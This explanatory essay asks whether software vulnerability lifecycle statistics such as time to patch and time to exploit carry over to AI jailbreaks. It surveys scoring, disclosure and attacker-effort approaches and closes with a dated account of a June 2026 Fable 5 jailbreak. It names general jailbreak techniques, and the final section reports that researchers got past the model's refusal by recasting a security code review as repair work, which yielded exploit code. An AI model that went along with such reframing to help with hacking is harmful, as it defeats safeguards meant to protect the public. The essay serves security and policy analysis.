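# Why software vulnerability lifecycle statistics may not transfer to AI jailbreaks

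## How software vulnerabilities are dated and counted, and what a jailbreak is

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break the security rules of the computer it runs on, for instance by reading another user's files or taking over the machine. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past the measures an AI developer uses to stop misuse, so that the model helps with something it would otherwise refuse. People look for both and sometimes publish what they find, and the companies responsible then try to fix the weakness. Security researchers have long dated these events for software, and they use the dates to calculate how long flaws survive, how fast vendors fix them and how long users stay exposed. These figures are relevant to decisions such as how quickly to install patches and whether a government should keep a flaw secret for its own use. Whether the same calculations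 make sense for jailbreaks is an open question, and the answer depends on how the software figures are produced and the assumptions behind them.

### The stages of a flaw's life

The vulnerability lifecycle is the series of dated stages a software flaw passes through, from its introduction in the code to the point where it no longer matters. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) proposed a lifecycle of seven stages and applied it to records of break-ins from the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of attacks.

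Birth is the creation of the flaw, usually by accident during the development of a large project. By convention, a flaw counts as born only once there is some chance that people will deploy the product, so a bug that in-house testers catch before then has no birth date. Discovery occurs when someone notices that the flaw affects security. The date of discovery is often unknowable because the finder may tell nobody. Disclosure occurs when the finder reveals the details to a wider audience, which may be a public mailing list or only the vendor.

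Correction occurs when the vendor releases a software or configuration change that removes the underlying flaw. Publicity occurs when knowledge of the flaw spreads widely, through a news story or an official advisory. Scripting occurs when someone packages the attack, as a program or written instructions, so that people with little skill can carry it out. Death occurs when the number of systems open to the flaw becomes insignificant, because administrators have patched or retired them or because attackers have lost interest.

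Birth, discovery and disclosure always come in that order, since each depends on the one before. The later stages can come in any order. The CERT center preferred a quiet disclosure, then a fix, a public advisory and a quick death, with no exploit script, but Arbaugh and colleagues rarely saw this sequence.

They tracked the state of each computer as well as the history of the flaw. A system is hardened when its administrator has installed every security fix, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised once an attacker has got in. Most systems move back and forth between hardened and vulnerable as people discover new flaws and administrators install the fixes. A fix therefore has a single release date, but it protects each computer only once that computer's administrator installs it.

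One of the paper's cases is a flaw in phf, a small web-based phone directory that came with two widely used web server packages. The programmers had failed to screen out one character from user input, which let outsiders run commands on the server. Arbaugh and colleagues give no date for the flaw's birth. Jennifer Myers discovered it and disclosed it on 5 February 1996 by posting the details to Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Over the next few weeks, IBM, the CERT center and its Australian counterpart issued advisories explaining how to correct the problem, so correction and publicity came almost together. The first known script for exploiting the flaw appeared in June 1996. Intrusions did not rise much until August, six months after the disclosure and correction. The last recorded intrusions were in November 1998, 33 months after disclosure, but the flaw has no firm date of death.

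The researchers had expected intrusions to climb after a flaw was discovered and fall once a patch came out. But in all three of their cases, a patch was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions, and the script seemed to trigger the surge in intrusions. They concluded that almost all the reported intrusions could have been prevented with fixes that already existed. However, sites chose whether to report, and the three cases were the flaws with the most incidents in the center's files, so the slow decline in intrusions may be typical only of the worst flaws.

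### Five statistics and a figure for each

Later researchers have used such dates to calculate averages over hundreds or thousands of flaws. Five quantities recur, and they differ in when the measurement starts and ends.

| Statistic | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in the code | a developer adds the flawed code | a developer adds the fix |
| Life of an undisclosed flaw | someone finds the flaw privately | the flaw becomes public |
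| Time to patch | the vendor learns of the flaw | the vendor releases a fix |
| Time to exploit | the vendor releases a fix | attackers first use the flaw (negative if they do so before the fix) |
| Window of exposure | the flaw enters a product | the last affected system has the fix |

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated that vulnerabilities stay in the code for about four years on average. They studied 5,914 flaws with CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities, in 11 open-source projects. The average ranged from about two years in the Chromium browser to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Finding the exact change that introduced a flaw is slow, so they used a heuristic that starts from the fix and estimates the flaw's age from the project's recorded history. These estimates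 can be well off for individual flaws and still give a good average over many. They checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origins other people had already traced by hand.

They also found that an exponential distribution describes the lifetimes fairly well. The share of flaws still in the code after *t* years is then e^(−λt), and the average lifetime is 1/λ. Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. With an average lifetime of four years, λ is 0.25 per year, and half the flaws are gone after about 2.8 years. Because the hazard is constant, a flaw that has survived ten years is no more likely to be removed in the coming year than a new one. The sample contains only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed.

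The lifespan of a zero-day, a flaw that has not been publicly disclosed, is harder to study because the people who hold zero-days keep them secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) draws on 207 exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) and their vulnerabilities, which came from a private research group and cover 2002 to 2016. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, which Defense Daily explains as the time from first private discovery to public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

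Some of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, and leaving them out would have made lifetimes look too short. Ablon used Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from medical statistics that counts such a case as having survived at least until the last observation. The method cannot correct for where the sample came from. Ablon warned that the results carry over only to similar datasets, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the collection small and possibly idiosyncratic. The 6.9 years does not conflict with the four years in the code, because the two studies start counting from different events and cover different flaws.

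Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, reports that vendors took an average of 52 days to patch the flaws the team reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. According to SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched on Average in 52 Days*, the team reported 376 flaws between 2019 and 2021, of which vendors fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, with 14 more on request if a patch is on the way. The average therefore describes vendors working to a deadline and may make the industry as a whole look faster than it is.

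A patch protects a system only after it is installed, and organizations have recently become slower and less thorough at installing them. The median time to full patching was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are actively using. The more than 13,000 organizations in Verizon's study had fully fixed only 26% of those flaws, down from 38%, CyberScoop reported.

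The most striking change is in time to exploit. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) gave an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025, so on average attackers were using a flaw a week before its patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures from the same series of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. The 2025 figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which bases the report's metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025 (Mandiant, 2026). Kutscher does not say how many flaws went into the mean or how Google's analysts estimated it.

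A few very early attacks can pull a mean below zero. Suppose attackers use two flaws 20 days after the patch and another 61 days before it. The mean is −7 days, although two of the three patches came first. Early attacks are common enough to have this effect. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. The statistic also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploits, so it doesn't estimate how soon attackers will use an average flaw, or whether they will use it at all.

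The window of exposure is the period in which a flaw can be used against a system that is not yet protected from it. Researchers rarely observe the whole window and usually measure parts of it. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured the part in which attackers already use a flaw that the public does not know about. They used data from 11 million computers whose owners ran Symantec's antivirus software and had agreed to share a record of the programs they downloaded. They started with flaws that had since become public, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when each file had first appeared.

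Attackers had exploited eighteen flaws before disclosure. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average, with a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as lower bounds because the download records began only in February 2008, and some attacks may have begun earlier. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

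Their data also show that published dates can be far off. Public databases gave an exploit release date in only four of the 18 cases. Those dates all fell within a day of disclosure, but working exploits had already been circulating for eight to 30 months. The two researchers never observed the end of the window. When they wrote up their results, 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to these flaws were still detecting attacks, and they concluded that four years of data were not enough to observe the whole lifecycle.

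### What the numbers take for granted

Each of these statistics is the average time between two dates, taken over many flaws. For that average to be meaningful and useful to a defender, five conditions must hold at least roughly.

Researchers can count flaws only if they can tell where one stops and the next begins. In software they rely mostly on CVE numbers for this, but a CVE number doesn't always correspond to a single flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues treat each number as one vulnerability, yet a single entry for the Bluetooth drivers in Linux traces back to five separate code changes spread over eight years. Arbaugh and colleagues had to merge two flaws in a mail server because most incident reports did not distinguish them. Deciding what counts as a flaw also takes some judgment, since one user's feature may be another's vulnerability. The CERT center went by what a reasonable user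 or administrator would accept. Still, a programmer can usually point to a software flaw in the code.

A vulnerability also has to be either present or absent. A given copy of phf either screened out the dangerous character or did not, which is why computers can be sorted into hardened and vulnerable ones. Arbaugh and colleagues concede that establishing the state of a real system with complete accuracy is extremely difficult, but the system still has a definite state.

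The stock of flaws must also be limited enough for finding one to matter. If attackers have a thousand equally good flaws available, the date a vendor fixes one of them is a poor measure of anyone's safety. Ablon raised this when discussing the long lives of zero-days, which could mean that flaws are hard to find or that software contains many of them, in which case disclosing one would give only modest protection. Researchers have not settled whether the stock of software flaws shrinks at all as flaws are found and fixed.

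Time to patch and the window of exposure are both measured up to a fix, on the assumption that a patched computer is safe from that particular attack. This assumption mostly holds, but there are exceptions. Linux developers removed one memory error during a routine clean-up, brought it back six months later with a new feature, and fixed it again within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues could deal with such cases by counting up to the last fix. Patches can also be faulty themselves, and Bilge and Dumitras cite a study in which more than 10% of security patches had bugs of their own.

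Exploitation also has to be a distinct, harmful event. An intrusion happens to a particular machine, at a particular time, against its owner's wishes. Arbaugh and colleagues counted an intrusion only when the evidence clearly showed that an attacker had got in through the flaw in question, and they excluded unsuccessful probes. Bilge and Dumitras also knew what they were trying to count, but they had weaker evidence, because their records show that a malicious file reached a computer but not that it ran.

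### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A user writes a request (a prompt) in ordinary language, and the model writes an answer. Developers add safeguards meant to stop misuse. They train the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training, and they use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those classified as harmful. They also monitor how people use the model and ban accounts that abuse it.

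Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe jailbreaking as inducing a model to violate safety policies. (The lifecycle in the title is that of the whole AI system, from data collection to maintenance, not that of a single flaw.) They distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which a model treats text controlled by an attacker, such as a passage hidden in a web page, as instructions. The two overlap, but a prompt injection may aim to steal data or misuse a connected tool without eliciting a forbidden answer.

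The survey's examples of jailbreaks include role-play, requests in other languages or in code, persuasion over several turns, and strings of characters appended to a request. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang trace jailbreaks to the model's training to follow instructions and the ambiguity of natural language. They also point out that the consequences depend on what the model has access to. A jailbreak may cause a plain chatbot to write forbidden text, or cause a system with more access to send messages or run programs.

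A jailbreak technique is a general way of getting past a model's safeguards, which an attacker can apply to many requests. A variant is a particular prompt or conversation that applies it. The usual measure of strength is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, over a stated set of requests, that a grader marks as successful:

attack success rate = attempts marked successful ÷ all attempts

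The grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful and useful. Testers set an attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker gets before the attack counts as failed. A universal jailbreak is a technique that unblocks most requests in a harmful domain.

For example, suppose a developer has forbidden a cooking assistant from giving dessert recipes. The developer has trained the model to decline requests for cake recipes, and a classifier checks every answer and blocks any that looks like a pudding recipe. A user then discovers that asking in a certain roundabout style often produces the recipe anyway. That style is the technique, and each message written in it is a variant.

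To measure how well a jailbreak technique works, a tester tries it once on each dessert in a list of 50. If the grader marks 20 answers as successes, the attack success rate is 40%. If the tester instead allows ten tries per dessert and counts a dessert as unblocked when any try works, the same technique on the same model might unblock 45 of the 50, or 90%. The rate also depends on the grader's standards, such as whether sweet bread counts as a dessert and whether a recipe without oven temperatures is useful enough to count as a success. A technique that unblocked nearly the whole list would be universal for desserts.

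Everything in this example has a rough software counterpart, and one could try to date the discovery, disclosure and repair of the roundabout style of asking. Researchers disagree about whether the five assumptions would then hold: that a jailbreak is one identifiable item, that it is either present or absent in a given model, that the stock of jailbreaks is limited enough for finding one to matter, that a patch can end one, and that using one is a distinct, harmful event.

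## Three views on treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities

Some security practitioners want to handle jailbreaks much as they handle software flaws, with shared records, severity scores and priority rankings. Researchers trying to extend vulnerability reporting to machine learning have found several places where the comparison fails. A third group, which tests safeguards, pays less attention to individual jailbreaks and measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards as a whole. The three groups rarely respond to one another directly. Much of the critical work covers machine learning in general, with image classifiers and spam filters as its examples, so applying it to jailbreaks takes some care.

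### Tracking and ranking reported jailbreaks

In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Chris Hughes argues for tracking jailbreaks. He thinks they are at the start of a lifecycle that software flaws have already gone through in the last twenty years, and are changing from surprising events into routine ones that organizations can manage with set procedures. This is a looser sense of "lifecycle" than the seven dated stages of Arbaugh and colleagues. Hughes is describing how an industry learned to manage a type of problem, and he could be right about that even if nobody could ever date a jailbreak's birth or death.

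Hughes begins with software security, where the industry accepted long ago that software would always have flaws and built systems to find, score, rank and fix them. Verizon's patching figures show that this work is still far from complete. Hughes expects jailbreaks to be permanent as well. He cites a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that full robustness is probably impossible, and a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. He considers this normal in security work and sees no reason to stop managing the problem.

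The closest precedent Hughes offers is injection, a family of attacks that includes SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. Developers have made these attacks much harder without eliminating them. Hughes grants that language models are a harder case. Their input is natural language, so manipulation is harder to distinguish from legitimate use than it is in a database query.

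If the problem is permanent, defenders need a way to decide what to deal with first. For software, they have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Hughes strongly criticizes how people have used it. A CVSS score measures theoretical severity, not whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to attackers. He cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. US federal agencies nevertheless based their repair deadlines on these scores for years, until CISA switched to a decision framework that considers more factors.

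Hughes reports better results from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features, along with data from companies and groups that monitor attacks. According to Hughes, an organization that follows EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. The software evidence therefore supports ranking by likely exploitation much better than ranking by severity.

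EPSS's success would be hard to repeat with jailbreaks. EPSS works because the software industry has a long public list of numbered flaws and a good deal of evidence about which ones attackers use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The reporting forms also range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Without shared records, a jailbreak scoring system would probably have to start with severity, which worked poorly on its own for software.

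One of two current efforts to score AI weaknesses is a shared standard for jailbreak severity, which Anthropic proposed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and has begun to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic expects the standard to help developers triage new findings and describe risk consistently to governments and other companies. The draft criteria cover how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. Hughes calls them a solid foundation but wants the standard to reflect where the model is running. A technique that is a minor problem in a customer service chatbot is serious in a model that can act on a company's production systems.

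The other effort comes from OWASP, an organization best known for its ranked lists of security risks. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8 when Hughes wrote. The system initially focuses on AI agents and covers much more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score, but its developers have added a decision-tree method so that users do not depend on severity alone. Hughes, who discloses that he is a founding member of the project, wants the jailbreak standard to move to OWASP or a similar body, because a scale that AI companies maintain for their own models would have a credibility problem. Vassilev is also a founding member, so at least one person who has argued formally that guardrails cannot be complete still thinks scoring their failures is worthwhile.

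The severity scale Hughes asks for requires less information than lifecycle statistics do. Developers can rank reported jailbreaks just by comparing them with one another. To estimate an average lifetime, researchers would also need to know how to tell one jailbreak from another, when each started working and when it stopped. A severity scale could therefore be very useful to developers even if none of the lifecycle averages made sense.

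### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics of the comparison have focused on repair. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT center, considered what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms and trained models received CVE numbers. In their terms, a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, whereas a mitigation reduces the impact but leaves the flaw in place. Nobody knew how to fix these flaws, so the CVE entries would stay open for an unknown length of time. Every trained model at the time was also vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, so every machine-learning system on the market would have had at least one open entry.

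An average time to patch means little under these conditions. Researchers can include entries that are still open by using the method Ablon used for zero-days. But if almost no entries ever close, they can conclude only that the average is longer than the study.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem. It reports on a workshop that groups at Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. The participants came from industry, universities, law and government, and Spring was one of the organizers. The report's main arguments are about AI models of every kind, and it mentions jailbreaks only in an endnote about ChatGPT users who were working together on prompts to defeat the chatbot's safety rules.

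Musser and colleagues describe four ways that weaknesses in AI models differ from ordinary software flaws. The AI weaknesses come from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training and hard to test for afterwards. Patching one may require retraining the model at great expense, possibly making it worse at ordinary tasks, and some may have no patch. The weaknesses can also be short-lived or specific to one copy of a model. If a developer updates a model continually, or if customers each adapt their own copy, an attack or defense that works on one version may fail on another.

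The remaining difference is uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make a facial recognition system less accurate. It is hard to say whether this person has attacked the system or just used it in a way the designers should have expected. Jailbreaks raise similar doubts, particularly in computer security, where defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic trains the classifiers on its Fable 5 model to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. Someone who gets an answer to a request in one of the middle categories may not have bypassed anything the developer firmly meant to forbid.

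The workshop participants also discussed how "unpatchability" would affect coordinated disclosure, the practice of keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has had time to fix it. One participant thought that more secrecy might be desirable, since publishing a flaw that has no patch exposes people to attack. Another argued that secrecy is useful mainly because it encourages vendors to produce a patch, so if no patch is coming, users should hear about the problem promptly and protect themselves in other ways. The group did not settle the question. Project Zero's 90-day deadline is based on the expectation that a vendor can finish a patch in about that time, and it would be hard to justify any particular number of days for a flaw that nobody knows how to remove.

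The case against patching is weaker for a complete product than for a model. Musser and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to define a patch for a model, and that some formal definitions have failed to guarantee that the weakness is gone. They add that patching may be easier in systems with several components, where a developer can, for example, filter the inputs. Many of the chatbots that people try to jailbreak today have several components. Their developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model, so the update can at least be dated, although the date does not show how completely it worked.

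Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, object on statistical grounds. Everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so one mistake does not show that anything needs fixing. In their example, a report that a spam filter let through one unwanted email is of little use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails might lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get around the filter. But some outputs are so unacceptable that a single one is enough to show that the model needs fixing. There is no general threshold, so someone has to judge each case.

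This distinction applies quite well to jailbreaks. A harmful answer that a user obtained once, after many attempts, resembles the missed email, and a technique that works repeatedly resembles the way around the filter. The distinction also suggests that a list of jailbreaks should contain techniques rather than individual bad answers, though people would still have to decide when two prompts use the same technique.

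Cattell and colleagues also write that models "lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states". Longpre and colleagues made the same point in nearly the same words two years later, but the two papers are not fully independent support for it. Ghosh co-wrote both, and both cite the same review of the challenges of machine learning for the claim. Neither paper reports an experiment testing it.

The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that one can't tell whether a particular attempt succeeded, but that seems too strong, since graders routinely make that judgment, even if they sometimes disagree. A more plausible reading for jailbreaks is that a model is neither open to an attack nor safe from it. If a technique works on 40% of requests, the model is neither "hardened" nor "vulnerable", the two categories Arbaugh and colleagues used for computers.

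A more practical objection in both papers is that most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, where users usually cannot see which version they are using. Once the developer changes something, outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem, so they cannot confirm the fix or say exactly when it was made. This obstacle has more to do with access than with the nature of jailbreaks, since the developer presumably knows when it changed the model and could publish the dates.

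Cattell and colleagues propose their own disclosure process. They define a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer would have to publish that intent and scope in a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limits. They suggest that the card include precise measures where possible. Their example is a malware detector whose developer promises that it will flag no more than 0.1% of harmless files and miss no more than 10% of malicious ones. Someone who finds a flaw would submit sample inputs along with outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer could accept or reject the report, and the sender could appeal to an independent panel. The system would store the samples from accepted reports and test later versions of the model against them, because a flaw absent from one version can return in the next.

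The published error rates partly answer the objection about states. A malware detector that misses 12% of malicious files exceeds the error rate published on its card, while one that misses 8% does not. Similarly, a chatbot developer could promise that no known technique would succeed on more than a stated share of harmful requests, and testers could determine on any given day whether the promise held. The state would be conventional, but researchers could date its changes.

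The drawback is that the developer decides what to promise. For example, Cattell and colleagues offer a sample statement for a model card that the model has no protections and that prompt injections are therefore out of scope. A developer that promises little would have few recorded flaws, and one that promises a lot might have many, even if their models were equally easy to misuse. Comparing flaw lifetimes or repair times across companies would then be misleading.

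Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to address fragmented reporting. In the summer of 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT center. Someone who finds a flaw can fill in one form and send the report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. This helps with jailbreaks because some work on models from more than one company. The person also reports whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. These answers separate incidents from hazards and vulnerabilities. If widely used, the tool would produce the standardized records that jailbreak trackers now lack. Longpre and colleagues have tested it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

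### Measuring the attacker's effort

Many of these difficulties come from treating each jailbreak as a separate item. A developer who only wants to know whether a model is safe enough to release may not need to do so. An alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) say that the results of attacks by hired testers are hard to connect to real decisions. They describe how a hypothetical developer could measure the time people need to evade its safeguards and use it to estimate the risk of misuse.

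The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents a path to some large-scale harm. Red teamers, whose job is to attack the system, then try to get the model to fulfill those requests by any approach they like. The developer records how long each person spends and how many requests that person gets through, which gives an evasion cost curve. Nobody has to decide whether two successes came from the same jailbreak. The method also accounts for partial success, because a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards.

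The developer can also measure other safeguards in time, so that refusals, classifiers and bans are all expressed in the same unit. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test and make the results more erratic, so the developer instead tells the testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their total. A separate team estimates the right penalty by finding ways around the identity checks for new accounts.

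The cooking assistant from earlier shows how such a figure could guide a decision. Suppose someone would need 40 hours to work out a difficult dessert alone and 10 hours with an assistant that answered freely, a saving of 30 hours. If getting past the safeguards takes 5 hours, the person still saves 25 hours. If it takes 50 hours, the person would finish sooner alone. The number of jailbreaks matters to this comparison only insofar as it affects how long it takes to find one.

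For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose a numerical model. The developer estimates the expected harm with and without releasing the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the release adds. The estimates depend on how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work and on how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer sets a limit in advance and releases the assistant only if the added risk stays below it.

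The procedure follows five steps that the UK AI Security Institute set out in its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. A developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must deal with, describes the safeguards, gathers and assesses evidence about how well they work (two of the steps), and combines everything into an argument about risk. Three of the paper's six authors listed the institute as their affiliation, so the two documents reflect a shared approach more than independent agreement.

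The approach improves on counting because it produces a number that bears directly on whether to release a model. However, the number's accuracy depends on several estimates that are difficult to make. The requests must represent what real attackers would ask for. The testers must be at least as capable and motivated as the attackers they stand in for. In this example, those attackers are novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so the result would not apply to a skilled and well-funded group. Some of the other inputs come from expert surveys. Clymer and colleagues present a worked example and do not report results for an actual model.

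Their measure, the effort an attacker needs, also changes over time for some of the same reasons that software risks do. A skilled tester may take weeks to find a technique, but once someone posts it online, the next person may need only a few minutes. Discovery and disclosure still matter because they lower the effort needed. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release and search social media and black markets for new techniques, as an attacker would.

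The developer in their example also commits to being able to bring the risk back down within a month of noticing that it is rising toward the limit, and it must forecast the risk at least that far ahead. The authors describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would take. This deadline resembles a time to patch, except that the period runs from when the estimated risk rises until the risk is acceptable again, whether or not any particular jailbreak has stopped working.

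### What they concede and where they still disagree

The critics are less opposed to borrowing from software security than their objections suggest. Musser and colleagues report that participants in the 2022 workshop thought existing methods for identifying, scoring and disclosing flaws were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and that the differences were too small to justify a separate set of processes. Musser and colleagues also point out that system administrators already leave machines with known flaws online when patching is slow or difficult. Spring and colleagues made no strong recommendation for or against CVE numbers. Cattell and colleagues see an urgent need for something like coordinated disclosure, but they disagree with the workshop participants in wanting separate identifiers and a new panel. Longpre and colleagues made their reports compatible with the CVE system.

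Hughes accepts the critics' central claim. He tells organizations to treat jailbreaks as a permanent feature of AI systems rather than a bug that someone will eventually patch. He borrows the habit of sorting problems by urgency from software, and he expects a jailbreak score to be misleading without information about exploitation and the system in question.

Clymer and colleagues still rely on finding and repairing individual jailbreaks. Their hypothetical developer pays people who report them and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. It adds these jailbreaks to its training data and updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours. A company that pays for jailbreaks has to decide whether a submission is new or a variant of one it already has, so it still faces the problem of counting in its daily work, even though that problem is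 absent from the risk estimate. The people who score jailbreaks, in turn, take effort into account. Under Anthropic's draft criteria, as Resilient Cyber reproduces them, a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries gets a lower score for ease of weaponization than one that works on the first or second try.

The remaining disagreements come down to five questions:

1. What should a single record describe? Hughes and Anthropic want to score techniques. Cattell and colleagues would record violations of a model's stated purpose, and Longpre and colleagues accept anything from a possible hazard to an incident that has already hurt someone. These choices would produce very different counts from the same set of events.

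2. How should people treat an attack that works only sometimes? One could lower its severity score, compare its success rate with a published limit, or add up the time that the failed attempts cost. Only the published limit yields a date on which a model became vulnerable or stopped being so.

3. Does finding one jailbreak leave fewer for attackers to find? Hughes thinks there are infinitely many ways to ask for the same thing, in which case removing one of them may do little for safety. Clymer and colleagues can leave the total unknown, because a shrinking supply would show up as a longer search.

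4. Does a repair have to be complete? Spring and colleagues treat the lack of a real fix as a serious departure from normal practice. For Hughes it is enough to make attacks less likely to succeed, and for Clymer and colleagues it is enough to keep the risk below the limit.

5. At what point does a jailbreak count as harmful? Longpre and colleagues ask whether harm has already occurred. Hughes looks at what the model has access to, and Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm before release, without waiting for an incident that someone could date.

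## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026, dated stage by stage

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after learning of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took both offline for nearly three weeks. The public record of dates is unusually complete, so the episode is a good test of the lifecycle that Arbaugh and colleagues proposed for software vulnerabilities. But most of the dates come from people with a stake in the outcome, and they disagree about whether there was a jailbreak.

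### Release, takedown and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch and found no universal jailbreak.

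Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune could not tell whether Amazon had acted on its own.

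Sources gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

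Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organizations. His letter said that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier.

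### What the researchers got the model to do

Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist, gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had sent her the report privately, and she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then used a series of manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

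Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. This code may be what Moussouris calls a test, since testing a repair often means trying the attack it should stop.

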